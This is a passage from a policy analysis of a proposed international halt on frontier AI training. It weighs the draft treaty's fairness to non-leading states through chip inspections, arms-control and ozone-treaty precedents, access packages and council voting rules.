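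## Would identical limits on the leading states answer the charge?

MIRI's draft would stop American and Chinese companies on the same day as everyone else, so its defenders can say that it applies one rule to all. Whether that answers the cartel charge depends on whether critics want formal equality, where the same rule applies to everyone, or substantive equality, where the rule leaves people in comparable positions or at least imposes comparable losses on them. Suppose a town forbids new buildings of more than three storeys. The rule is the same for every landowner, but whoever finished a ten-storey tower last year now has the only tower in town, and the owner of an empty plot can no longer build one.

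### What the two founders would have to accept

The heaviest duties in the draft concern chips, and the United States and China own almost nine-tenths of the world's AI compute by RAND's count. Each founder would have to move every cluster above 16 H100s into declared sites within 120 days. It would also have to give the coalition's technical body a register of those chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

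In an appendix, Scher and colleagues set out a schedule in which monitoring would begin on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100s, then reach sites with more than 1,000 by day 10 and those with more than 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters could take two years, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty text. The leading states' biggest data centres would therefore open to foreign inspectors before anyone else's. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, by contrast, other countries would have opened to inspection before the United States gave up its bombs.

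Monitoring would be continuous, using inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun declared jobs to check the declarations. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so the technical body could also require cables fast enough to run a model but too slow to train a large one. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

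To enforce the research ban, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track their employment, and place auditors inside organisations such as former AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Most of the companies they counted are American or Chinese, so this part of the regime would intrude far more on the founding states' citizens than on anyone in Indonesia or Nigeria.

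Each founder would also check the other with its own satellites and intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Scher and colleagues expect each to suspect the other of hiding chips. The Americans would have some reason for suspicion, because smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. By their figures, a training run on 1,000 chips would reach the training ceiling in under 12 days and ten times the ceiling in about four months.

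So the founders would carry most of the daily burden of inspection, but they would have an advantage when one state accused another of cheating. Any member could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the governing council's decision. But the council must agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, a power Brazil would not have. Scher and colleagues borrowed challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it.

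The draft also allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreigners. Any member could use this clause, but it would most help the states with the most secret computing. Scher and colleagues concede that treating sites differently might look unfair and weaken the agreement.

### Inspections the nuclear powers could decline

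Nuclear inspections are far less equal. By May 2023, 182 states had comprehensive agreements with the IAEA covering all the nuclear material in their territory, according to the agency's *Safeguards agreements*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept any inspections. Each has volunteered a list of sites that the agency may choose from.

The voluntary offers began as an answer to a complaint much like the cartel charge. In 1967, during the treaty negotiations, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that inspections would fall only on them. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their nuclear plants and learn their trade secrets, while American competitors faced no inspections. By late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty. On 2 December President Johnson promised to open all American nuclear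 activities to the same inspections, except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later, and West Germany and Japan said publicly that the offers mattered to them. The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation recounts this history in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

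Governments that complain about unequal rules may therefore settle for a symbolic concession, and under this one the IAEA has inspected few American sites. The United States decides which sites go on the list for inspection and can remove one if it becomes important to national security. When the agreement took effect in December 1980, the list had more than 200 facilities, and the IAEA first chose two reactors and one fuel factory for full inspection. Since then its inspectors have visited twelve facilities licensed by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, lists ten sites under inspection across the five nuclear-weapon states in 2022, with only one each in the United States and Russia.

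The number was small more because of the expense and limited use of inspections than because of American reluctance. Washington and London had offered as many sites as there were in all the non-nuclear states put together, so inspecting every one would have doubled what the IAEA spent on inspections. Australia and others proposed full inspections only where a plant was of advanced design or commercially sensitive, and by the end of 1984 the agency had covered every American factory that made fuel for power reactors. Inspections in Japan are meant to catch the government diverting material to a bomb, but the United States may lawfully make bombs, so inspecting an American reactor mainly reassures America's competitors.

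An AI halt would reverse this logic. The two leading states would be the most able to break the ceiling, so the system's main purpose would be to inspect them, and each would insist on inspections for its own safety. Other countries could expect those inspections to last because they would depend on the founders' distrust of each other, not their generosity. But if Washington and Beijing ever agreed to overlook each other's violations, no other member could order an inspection.

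### A treaty that disarmed its owners

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 treats its members much more equally than the nuclear treaty does. It forbids every member to make chemical weapons and required those that had stocks to destroy them, as Chemistry World explains in *World's declared stockpiles of chemical weapons destroyed as US finishes the job*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2023), which inspects compliance, confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last munition in any declared stock on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky. By then, inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes.

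The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it (Rozei, 2023, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*). Its equal terms did not attract many more states than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members, but they did bring in India, which has refused the nuclear treaty since 1968. India had destroyed its own chemical stock by 2009. Chemical weapons mattered much less to India's security than the option of a nuclear bomb, but its decision to join suggests that its objection to the nuclear treaty's two classes of state was not wholly a pretext.

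The leaders in AI would find the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention harder to follow. An American government editorial broadcast by VOA described the weapons that the United States destroyed as obsolete, and they earned no revenue, whereas the strongest AI models are their owners' most valuable products. The United States also took until 26 years after the convention came into force to destroy its last declared weapon. Until they finished, the possessors still had weapons that others could not acquire. The convention's deadline made this inequality temporary, even though the United States missed it.

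The word "declared" matters too, because a government can leave weapons off its declaration. Hammoud's *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency, says Syria is working with inspectors to get rid of chemical weapons that its ousted government never declared. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that inspectors confirmed in September that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction there since 2014. If a government could hide bombs from inspectors for a decade, it could hide a computer file more easily.

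The table compares the two treaties with MIRI's draft and with Amodei's September plan, an example of a slowdown that preserves a lead. Under that plan, democracies would slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed and would keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft halt | Slowdown that preserves a lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
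| Who must stop building | States without nuclear weapons | Every member | Every member, above the ceiling | Nobody; the leaders go more slowly |
| What the leaders do with what they have | Keep it and negotiate | Destroy it | Keep using it | Keep using and improving it |
| Who is open to inspection | Non-nuclear states fully; the five at a few sites | Every member | Every member, more lightly at sensitive sites | The companies that slow down |
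| Can others catch up? | Not lawfully | Nothing left to catch up with | Only to the ceiling | Yes, but without the best chips |

The slowdown's pace and chip controls are both designed to preserve the leaders' lead, so a Chinese critic could fairly call it a cartel. It can still look generous to followers, because it burdens the leaders' companies and leaves others free to train. Under MIRI's draft, any lasting advantage would come from the clause on existing models and from the control of chips.

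### What to do with the kept models

The draft leaves the kept models in service, but negotiators could instead have the owners delete, retire or share them, or place them in escrow.

Deleting the models would come closest to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Owners would lose their income from the models, and researchers would lose the best examples for studying how advanced AI goes wrong, which a halt is partly meant to give them time to do. Inspectors could confirm that no monitored site was running a deleted model, but they couldn't rule out that its owner had kept a copy. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would make a secret copy riskier to keep.

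An owner who retired a model would take it out of service but could keep the file. The income would stop, but the owner could restart the service as soon as the halt ended or collapsed. Retirement would therefore preserve more of the leaders' advantage than deletion, and it would be easier to check. The draft already requires operators to declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors could repeat a declared job with the permitted model to see whether the answers matched. Small-scale cheating would remain possible, because the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, has about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold one of the largest open models. An owner could run a retired model there for a few engineers but could not sell it to millions of customers.

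Negotiators would have to decide which models to retire. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the warships to be scrapped by name, and a similar list of AI models would be short, since only about 30 had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train as of 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The choice of compute threshold would favour some companies. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would retire OpenAI's GPT-4, the first model to pass it, and spare DeepSeek's V3, a newer model trained with about a third as much compute as the threshold. Testing what each model can do would be a fairer way to choose, though the companies would argue over the tests.

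Retirement would also affect the United States and China differently. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and anyone with a few chips could keep running them even if they were listed for retirement. The strongest American models are mostly private, so retirement could remove them from the market almost completely. US officials could therefore see a rule that closed the gap between the founders and everyone else as favoring China.

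Under escrow, a custodian would hold a model and allow only agreed uses. Scher and colleagues suggest mechanisms that could serve here, though they intend them to discourage withdrawal. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side shut down the other's chip clusters, or the founders could move key AI infrastructure to third countries that could seize it if either withdrew. A model that ran only in such a place could still serve customers and earn money, but no single government could train it further or turn it to military use. Its owner would lose sole control and worry about theft. The custodian could check that the deposited model was the real one by comparing its answers with those of the public service, but this would not show whether the owner had kept other copies.

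Sharing a model would mean giving other members a copy, or at least equal rights to use one. Unlike deletion, sharing would be fairly easy to verify, because the recipients could test what they received, though they could not tell whether the owner had held back a better, unreleased model. Under Article XIII of the draft, members will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. This rule is a sensible precaution against handing out copies, but there is much less reason to apply it to a model that runs on the owner's machines for foreign users.

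The owners would lose nothing they have now if the models stayed in use. This would also be the easiest arrangement to police, since inspectors would only have to look for new training. That is a respectable reason for the draft's choice that does not depend on favouring the leaders.

The draft also limits its technical body to testing models that companies train, or train further, under the agreement. A strong private model that its owner finished before the halt and did not train further would escape testing, while inspectors could examine a much weaker new model from Jakarta. Extending the tests to models finished before the halt would remove this inequality and probably make the halt safer.

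One compromise would let owners keep their models for a fixed period and retire them in stages, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with chemical weapons. Owners could go on earning for, say, five years, and users would have time to switch to smaller models. Newcomers would know when the owners' privilege would end. The danger is that owners could seek an extension, with strong support from customers who had come to depend on the models during those five years.

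### The case that equal limits are enough

Equal limits would remove the feature of the nuclear bargain that Singh called apartheid, because no state could lawfully do what the others could not, and the founders would submit to the limits first. A Chinese inspector could withhold approval for a training run in California, and an American inspector could do the same in Hangzhou. The five nuclear-weapon states have accepted nothing comparable. The members of the governing council would also pay the technical body's regular budget, so the two richest participants would fund the inspection of everyone else.

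The leaders would give up more, too. By the draft's figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the training ceiling in under three hours. Companies built such clusters to train models far beyond that ceiling, and they would have to find another use for most of that investment. A country with no cluster above 16 chips would have nothing to register, move or open to inspectors.

Defenders can add that a rule is not to blame for every inequality it leaves in place. The Chemical Weapons Convention left the United States with far stronger armed forces than Malta, but few people would call it a cartel for that reason, because it did nothing to stop Malta from building tanks. On this view, a halt is to blame only for the gaps it keeps open. The American advantage in compute was already growing without a halt, and a critic who wants the halt to abolish it is asking for a general redistribution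 of technology, a separate and possibly worthwhile goal.

### What equal limits would leave

The draft's cap on chip production weakens this defence because it would help to keep the compute gap open. Under the draft, the cap should allow for "replacement of aging chips" and modest expansion. States with the most chips have the most to replace, so a cap built on replacement would leave the world's compute distributed roughly as it is now. The council could allocate the new chips differently without raising total production.

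More compute would still be an advantage under an identical ceiling, because the ceiling limits the size of each training run but not the number of runs. A company with 100,000 H100s could in theory complete about 3,000 runs of the maximum size in a year if inspectors approved them all, while a laboratory with 1,000 could complete about 30. The company could try far more ideas for a medical model, for example, and keep the best. Inspectors could narrow the difference by treating a batch of near-identical runs as one. The draft's definition of a training run seems to permit this, because it covers large-scale searches over training settings.

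Monitoring would cost small countries more relative to the size of their economies. MIRI expects them to hesitate over the expense and proposes that richer members share it. An existing data centre with more than 10,000 H100s, such as one owned by a large American company, could usually stay where it was and accept inspectors. The owner of a few hundred chips, perhaps a university in São Paulo, would probably have to move them to someone else's building and use them remotely. The purpose is to keep the number of inspected sites manageable.

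Know-how would be even harder to equalise, since nobody can confiscate experience, and it would give the leaders a head start whenever training resumed. Everyone else therefore has a stake in who decides when the limits end, and equal limits do not settle that question. Scher and colleagues consider, but do not adopt, a more radical way to reduce the gap, in which the coalition would shut down chip production and destroy existing chips. A state that wanted to build superintelligence might then need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary industry. The leaders' lead in compute would largely disappear, but so would most of the AI services that people everywhere use.

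Retiring the kept models raises the same difficulty. It would close the gap between the leaders and the rest, as in the earlier example where every state ended at 80, but only by making everybody's AI worse. An Indian company that hoped to compete with American models might welcome that, but a Kenyan clinic that relied on one of those models to read scans would lose it and gain only a chance to compete with AI companies, which it had no plans to do.

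## Offers of access to permitted AI tools

A clinic that uses an American model to read scans worries about whether the model will still be available next year, and at what price, and has no wish to train a rival. The founders of a halt could try to answer the cartel charge by promising every member access to the AI tools a halt would still allow, such as existing models and narrow systems for weather, medicine or driving. The preamble to MIRI's draft commits members to "seeking to preserve access" to the benefits of AI, and Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a reason to join, but no article of the draft obliges anyone to supply a model.

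Governments want to use AI, build it, share in its profits and help decide its rules. An offer of access might meet any of the first three demands or only the first, depending on what the coalition's founders mean by access.

### Six kinds of access

Paid use leaves customers more dependent on the company than any other kind of access. The customer sends a request over the internet, the company's computers run the model, and the customer pays by volume. A foreign customer gets much the same model as one in California. The company can monitor for misuse and close abusers' accounts, but it can close any other account just as easily. The Cairo Review considers this kind of access the most effective chokepoint in AI, because a seller cannot recall a chip once it is abroad but can end a service at any time. It adds that companies tend to cut off more customers than export rules require.

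Guaranteed use is the same service with a binding promise about its price, quality and duration. The promise's value depends on who could enforce it if the supplier's government ordered the supplier to stop. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, the satellite network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and Musk has said that the country's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off".

No supplier can cut off a country's access to an open-weight model, but the model becomes outdated and the country has to find the chips and electricity to run it. The main drawback is misuse, because users can remove a model's safeguards.

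A compute allocation gives a country a fixed number of AI chips, or a share of each year's production. MIRI's draft gives members only a presumption that they may buy chips. It also lets the coalition fit chips with remote switches, which the governing council could use if it could not verify compliance. Even without switches, a country's supply could run out, since chips typically last only a few years.

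Helping to build local AI systems means training engineers, collecting data and adapting models to local needs. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) cites InkubaLM, a small South African model for languages including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. No one can take back the skills people gain, although engineers can emigrate. In some places, training would have to start with basic computer skills. Brookings reports that across 15 African countries, only 9 per cent of people aged 15 to 24 have them.

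A share of revenue would come from a levy on earnings from the models kept under the halt. It is one of the offers that leave a recipient government most independent, because the government can spend the money as it likes, including on AI from other suppliers, though the payments could stop.

| Kind of access | Can a supplier withdraw it? | Who pays? | As good as what the leaders use? | Builds local skill? | Misuse risk |
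|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid use | Yes, at once | The user | Usually | Little | Low |
| Guaranteed use | Only by breaking a promise | Open to negotiation | If the promise covers it | Little | Low |
| Open weights | No | The user, for chips and power | Some months behind, and ageing | Some | High |
| Compute allocation | Partly, through switches or by refusing replacements | A fund or the buyer | Depends on the models it runs | Yes | Moderate, if inspectors watch the site |
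| Help to build local systems | Not the skill itself | Usually donors | Rarely, except on local tasks | Most of all | Low for small models |
| Share of revenue | Yes, at the next payment | Owners of kept models | Provides money, not AI | Only if spent on it | None directly |

Offers that provide AI itself tend to be harder to police the more freedom they give the recipient country. A coalition worried about misuse would therefore have a real safety reason to offer little besides paid use, which is also what its companies would most like to sell. Offering a share of revenue avoids the conflict between the country's freedom and preventing misuse, because a payment to a health ministry doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

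### A bargain or a debt

Earlier proposals mostly treated access as a reward for cooperation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international body that would give members safe AI technology in return for accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. The proposal is modeled on bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries, including advance market commitments, in which donors promise to buy a product at an agreed price before it exists. A fund could buy AI services for clinics in the same way. The paper notes that private firms may refuse to give the deep access to their models that some socially useful applications need.

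*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium and a single international project allowed to do the most advanced research. Most countries would join the moratorium but not the research, and would accept this for the economic benefits and greater safety. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an article on sharing benefits, but it only commits members to collaborate "in good-faith" on measures to distribute them. It specifies no amount, date or payer. The nuclear powers made a similar good-faith promise about disarmament in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it has done little to constrain them.

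*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it, and that a mere opportunity to benefit is not enough. Its five arguments are based on human rights, the good that sharing could do, the luck of where a person is born, the common stock of knowledge behind every invention, and the injustice of the world economy. One of the paper's examples is the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than a century to protect their business.

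The human rights argument starts from the Universal Declaration of 1948, which includes a right to share in the benefits of science. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary to secure basic rights, and that the argument weakens once people's basic needs are met. It therefore supports providing a diagnostic tool to a poor clinic much more strongly than providing a chatbot to a bank, and it gives no government a claim to the best model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also treat the claim to benefit from a technology as separate from any right to a say in how it is governed.

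If they are right, a coalition would have trouble using access as a reward. Withholding medical AI from a country whose government refused to sign would mean bargaining with something the coalition owed to that country's patients. Withholding AI chips is easier to defend, because an outsider could use thousands of unmonitored chips to break the halt, while an AI tool that reads medical scans poses no such danger.

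### Delay and money in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most generous precedent. *Article 5*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year delay compliance by ten years to meet its basic domestic needs. Later groups of chemicals have their own timetables. For one group, developing countries had to freeze their use in 2013 and cut it by about two-thirds by 2025, and they must end nearly all of it by 2030, a decade after rich countries.

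Rich members also pay into the Multilateral Fund, set up in 1991, which finances projects, technical advice and training in developing countries. Its first three-year budget was $160 million and its budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, for a total of about $6.2 billion over 36 years. UNEP reports estimates of $1.2 to $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) says the members would consider the amount at their November meeting.

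The most useful part of the Montreal Protocol for an AI treaty is the clause in Article 5 recognising that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on whether the promised money and technology arrive. A country that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the other members, who must decide at their next meeting how to respond. Until then, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against it. Recipients therefore keep some leverage after signing, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty's non-nuclear members largely gave up in 1995.

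The ozone treaty's ten-year delay for developing countries is harder to copy in an AI halt. Chemical makers had found or could find substitutes, and a refrigerator with the new coolant keeps food just as cold, but no substitute exists for training a stronger model. Letting any developing country train without limit for ten years would also defeat a halt. The ozone treaty's exception favoured developing countries, whereas the exception in MIRI's draft, which lets existing models be kept, mostly favours the leaders.

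Negotiators could grant a narrower delay that gives newcomers some years to train models, under inspection, up to the level of those kept under the halt. This carries a real safety risk, because a new model's abilities are hard to predict. It would be safer to give poorer members extra time to move small chip clusters into declared sites, or free inspections for a decade.

### Nuclear aid and vaccines

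Besides carrying out inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency runs a technical cooperation programme that helps poorer countries treat cancer with radiation, breed hardier crops and control insect pests. The programme is one of the main ways these countries receive the peaceful technology promised in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It builds skill, and the risk of misuse is modest because hospital equipment is of little use for making a nuclear bomb.

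The weakness of the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical aid is its funding. Members must contribute to the regular budget, which covers inspections, but contributions to the technical cooperation fund, which supports work such as the cancer programme, are voluntary. The fund's target was roughly €90 million a year in the early 2020s, and governments have usually paid most of it. Developing countries have complained for decades that inspections have an assured budget and aid does not. The aid is also a weak incentive to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Pakistan, which has never signed it, receives aid as an ordinary member of the agency. MIRI's draft has a similar imbalance, with an assured budget for inspectors and no fund for access.

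Laboratories around the world send flu samples to a World Health Organization (WHO) network, and companies use them to make vaccines. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. The dispute led to four years of negotiation, which produced the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. Under the framework, a vaccine maker that receives samples with pandemic potential signs a contract and chooses commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it comes off the production line, or reserving 10 per cent at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also together pay about $28 million a year.

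This exchange resembles an AI bargain more closely than aid does, because the poorer side held a virus that the richer side needed. Non-leading states can likewise deny a halt coalition their signatures, their data and permission for inspectors to enter. Their bargaining position is strongest before they join, so they would be wise to get the terms in writing by then, just as the WHO contracts set terms before a pandemic begins.

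No influenza pandemic has tested those contracts, but Covid-19 tested a looser promise. COVAX, an international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and had reached only one billion by January 2022. Rich countries had bought up much of the early supply. India, a developing country, also put its own citizens first, restricting exports from its largest manufacturer when infections surged at home in the spring of 2021. A guarantee of AI services would face the same pressure if a chip shortage left companies unable to serve everyone.

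### What China and the United States offer now

Both leading states already court other countries with AI, although neither has tied its offer to a halt. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping promised three things over five years, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China would give thirty countries the use of MAZU, its AI system for warning of dangerous weather. It would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars. It would also set up centres for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

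Some of this is already happening. China Daily's *Initiatives boost early weather warnings* (2026) reports the delivery of an upgraded warning system to Djibouti the same day. Flood and storm warnings save lives, a weather system is hard to misuse, and any of the proposed halts would allow it. The training offer is smaller than it sounds, since five thousand places over five years come to a thousand a year, or fewer than eight for each of some 130 developing countries. *Training course on intelligent platform draws 30-nation delegation* (Wang, 2026) describes one course, held in Shanghai in June for meteorologists from more than 30 nations. It lasted five days, which is long enough to learn to operate a warning system but not to build one.

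The American offer is commercial. Under a presidential order, the Commerce Department designates groups of companies, or consortia, that sell a complete package of chips, data services, models, security and applications. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026), and in November the department named the first 33 consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will present the consortia's packages to foreign buyers as a "menu", and that chosen deals get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November companies could also apply for single deals without offering a complete package.

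Unlike a weather tool, the American AI Exports Program can supply hardware, but the buyer pays for it. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) gives the programme's purpose as extending American leadership in AI and reducing other countries' reliance on adversaries' technology. Packages may not include Chinese companies or technologies, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Another firm's summary, Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, says proposals look stronger if they target markets where American involvement could sway a buyer away from a rival's technology. A proposal for a poor country that no rival is courting would look weaker on this criterion.

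In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn Washington against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Foreign governments should have a similar concern, because an offer of access compensates a country for joining a halt only if it provides more than the country could already buy.

At present, governments can also use the rivalry between the United States and China to get better terms. Kenya, for example, can take weather warnings from Beijing and data centres from an American consortium, which gives each a reason to improve its offer. If the two countries governed a halt together, their companies would still compete for customers, but their governments would have less need to outbid each other for Kenya's goodwill.

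### A package for one country

A hypothetical middle-income country of 50 million people has universities, public hospitals, a national language that the big models handle badly, and no frontier developer. The founders of a halt like the one in MIRI's draft offer it a package with four parts.

Under one version of the offer, a country gets guaranteed use of one American and one Chinese model. It gets the same versions as the suppliers' domestic customers, at no higher price, and two years' notice before either service can end. A neutral custodian holds a copy of each model and runs it for the country if the supplier stops early. This makes the promise partly enforceable without loosening the limit on AI training.

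It also gets 2,000 H100 chips in an inspected data centre, which cost about $62 million at the 2025 price in MIRI's draft. Per person, this is roughly three times the public pool of 18,000 chips that Brookings describes in India. The country uses 1,800 of its chips to run an open-weight model such as China's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Ng and Chan. At half a byte per parameter, the model fills 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than 16 H100s can hold, so each copy might run on 32 chips. If each copy answers 300 people at once, the 56 copies serve about 17,000 people at any moment. If the average worker needs the model a twentieth of the time, that covers some 340,000 workers, probably enough for the country's doctors and nurses but not for its teachers as well.

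The other 200 chips are for building models. By the draft's arithmetic, they could adapt an existing model to the national language in about six days, using the full 10^23 FLOP allowed, or, if inspectors approved, train a new model up to the ceiling in about two months. The third part of the package pays for training 300 engineers over five years and for jobs at the centre afterwards, since many of them would otherwise leave.

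The centre would cost about $31 million a year, or 62 cents for each inhabitant, if the chips need replacing every four years and buildings, power and staff together cost as much as the chips. The ozone fund's current budget would pay for centres in only ten such countries. Centres in a hundred would cost about $3.1 billion a year, which a 3 per cent levy would raise if the kept models earned a little over $100 billion a year. The serving speeds, staffing costs and length of service are guesses, but rich countries could pay for this even if those guesses were off by a factor of two.

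If both suppliers cut the country off on the same day, the custodian's copies take over, provided its host government allows it. If that fails too, the hospitals switch to the open model, which works somewhat less well, and everyone else loses the service. With only paid use, the hospitals would have lost it too, unless somebody had bought chips in advance.

The country can already buy a subscription, download Kimi K3 and order chips, so the new benefits in the package are the guarantee, the escrow, the subsidy and the engineers. If the founders offered only paid use and a promise that open models would stay legal, the country would give up the freedom to train larger models and get nothing new in return.

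### Dependence and the right to build

Critics can accept all this and still say that countries given access without the right to build remain dependent. The usual reply is that most countries could not build frontier AI anyway, so a halt takes from them a right they could never use. A good deal of evidence supports this. The Cairo Review puts the cost of developing OpenAI's GPT-4 at over $100 million, including research and staff, and expects such costs to pass $1 billion by 2027. Brookings counts only 32 countries with specialised AI data centres, and Africa and Latin America together have 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

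But the reply is largely wrong about MIRI's ceiling, which lies well below the frontier. In about 18 days, the 2,000 chips in the hypothetical package could do the 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training that produced DeepSeek's V3. In two months, they could do ten times the ceiling. A middle-income country that could not match the best American company could therefore still build a model the halt forbids, for the price of a large hospital. The reply is nearly right about the highest ceiling anyone has proposed, 10^27 FLOP, which the same chips would need 16 years to reach.

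The ability to build AI models also has value for people who never use it, because a supplier that knows its customer could train a decent substitute within a year has a reason to keep its prices down. A halt would weaken that threat for the strongest models, and open-weight models would replace it only in countries with the chips to run them.

Dependence on foreign technology is common, though, and often harmless. Most countries import their aircraft engines and many of their medicines, and few want to make their own. The Cairo Review proposes that regions share research centres and buy AI infrastructure jointly, which would give small states more bargaining power with suppliers and spread the cost of a data centre. It adds that access is most valuable where domestic institutions can use it well, and no coalition could supply those institutions.

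If a halt is to last for decades, the skills a package builds may matter more than the quality of the models it provides. A country that had only subscribed to models would have nobody able to train a large one when the limits ended, while a country that had trained small models under inspection would at least have engineers with some of the skills.

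## Voting power and a say in the rules

Engineers trained during a halt could not use all their skills until the limits were lifted. Under MIRI's draft, the limits could be lifted only if the United States and China both agreed, and no other member could force or block that decision. Modi's call for equal participation in setting international rules would apply to decisions like this one.

### Five decisions

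After a halt began, its members would have to make five kinds of decision:

- what the training ceiling should be as algorithms improve
- which research to forbid and which training methods to approve
- whom to inspect, and how to punish violations
- how to distribute chips, AI tools and money
- when the halt should end

Some of the coalition's decisions would need to be faster than others. If somebody discovered how to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual compute, the coalition might have to lower the ceiling on training compute within days. It could distribute chips once a year, as part of a budget. Ending the halt six months late would deprive the world of some useful technology, but ending it six months early might be fatal if advocates of a halt are right about the danger.

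Countries would also care about different decisions. A company in Bangalore that wanted to train its own models would care about the ceiling and the list of approved methods. A Kenyan clinic would mainly care about distribution. Owners of kept models would have a strong interest in the end date, because newcomers could then lawfully start to compete with them.

### A council of two

In the draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council that settles overall policy, adopts the budget and chooses the head of the technical body for a four-year term. Every new decision needs the consent of both. Other states can recommend amendments, but the council "is not obligated to adopt them", and an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees on it. Brazil could therefore be bound by amendments its parliament never approved. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, an amendment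 binds only the states that ratify it. Every three years, a conference of all members reviews how the agreement is working, but it has no power to change anything.

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for this design. No agreement would work without the two countries that lead in AI, so they would have an outsized say whatever its terms. An agreement is also quickest and easiest to modify when few parties have to consent. Finally, they argue that requiring consensus protects the halt from short-term pressure to relax it, since a single founder can refuse.

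Two governments that distrust each other can take longer to agree than twenty that don't, which weakens the argument from speed. The head of the technical body could lower the ceiling in an emergency, but after thirty days either founder could cancel the change by withholding its consent. Requiring both founders' consent prevents either from weakening the halt alone, but also from strengthening it.

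Consensus would also let each founder block a judgement against itself. The draft permits a member to use force, as a last resort, against a state that is building superintelligence, and the council would then review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. If the United States or China carried out such an attack, it could veto a finding that it had acted wrongly.

The council can expand. Scher and colleagues leave the choice of new members to negotiation, but expect the council to admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. By that standard the Netherlands, home of ASML, has a better claim than Nigeria, which has over ten times as many people. Because the council works by consensus, each new member would get a veto, so expansion would give up some of the speed that justified a small council. China and the United States might each hesitate to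 give a veto to a state friendly to the other.

### Votes and voting power

A coalition could instead give every member votes and give the leaders more of them. This would sound fairer, but the number of votes a state holds can be a poor guide to its influence. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf showed this with the county board of Nassau, New York, whose six representatives had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A motion needed 58 of the 115 votes. Any two of the three largest representatives could pass it, but one of them could not, even with the support of all three smaller ones, so the representative with 21 votes could never affect a result.

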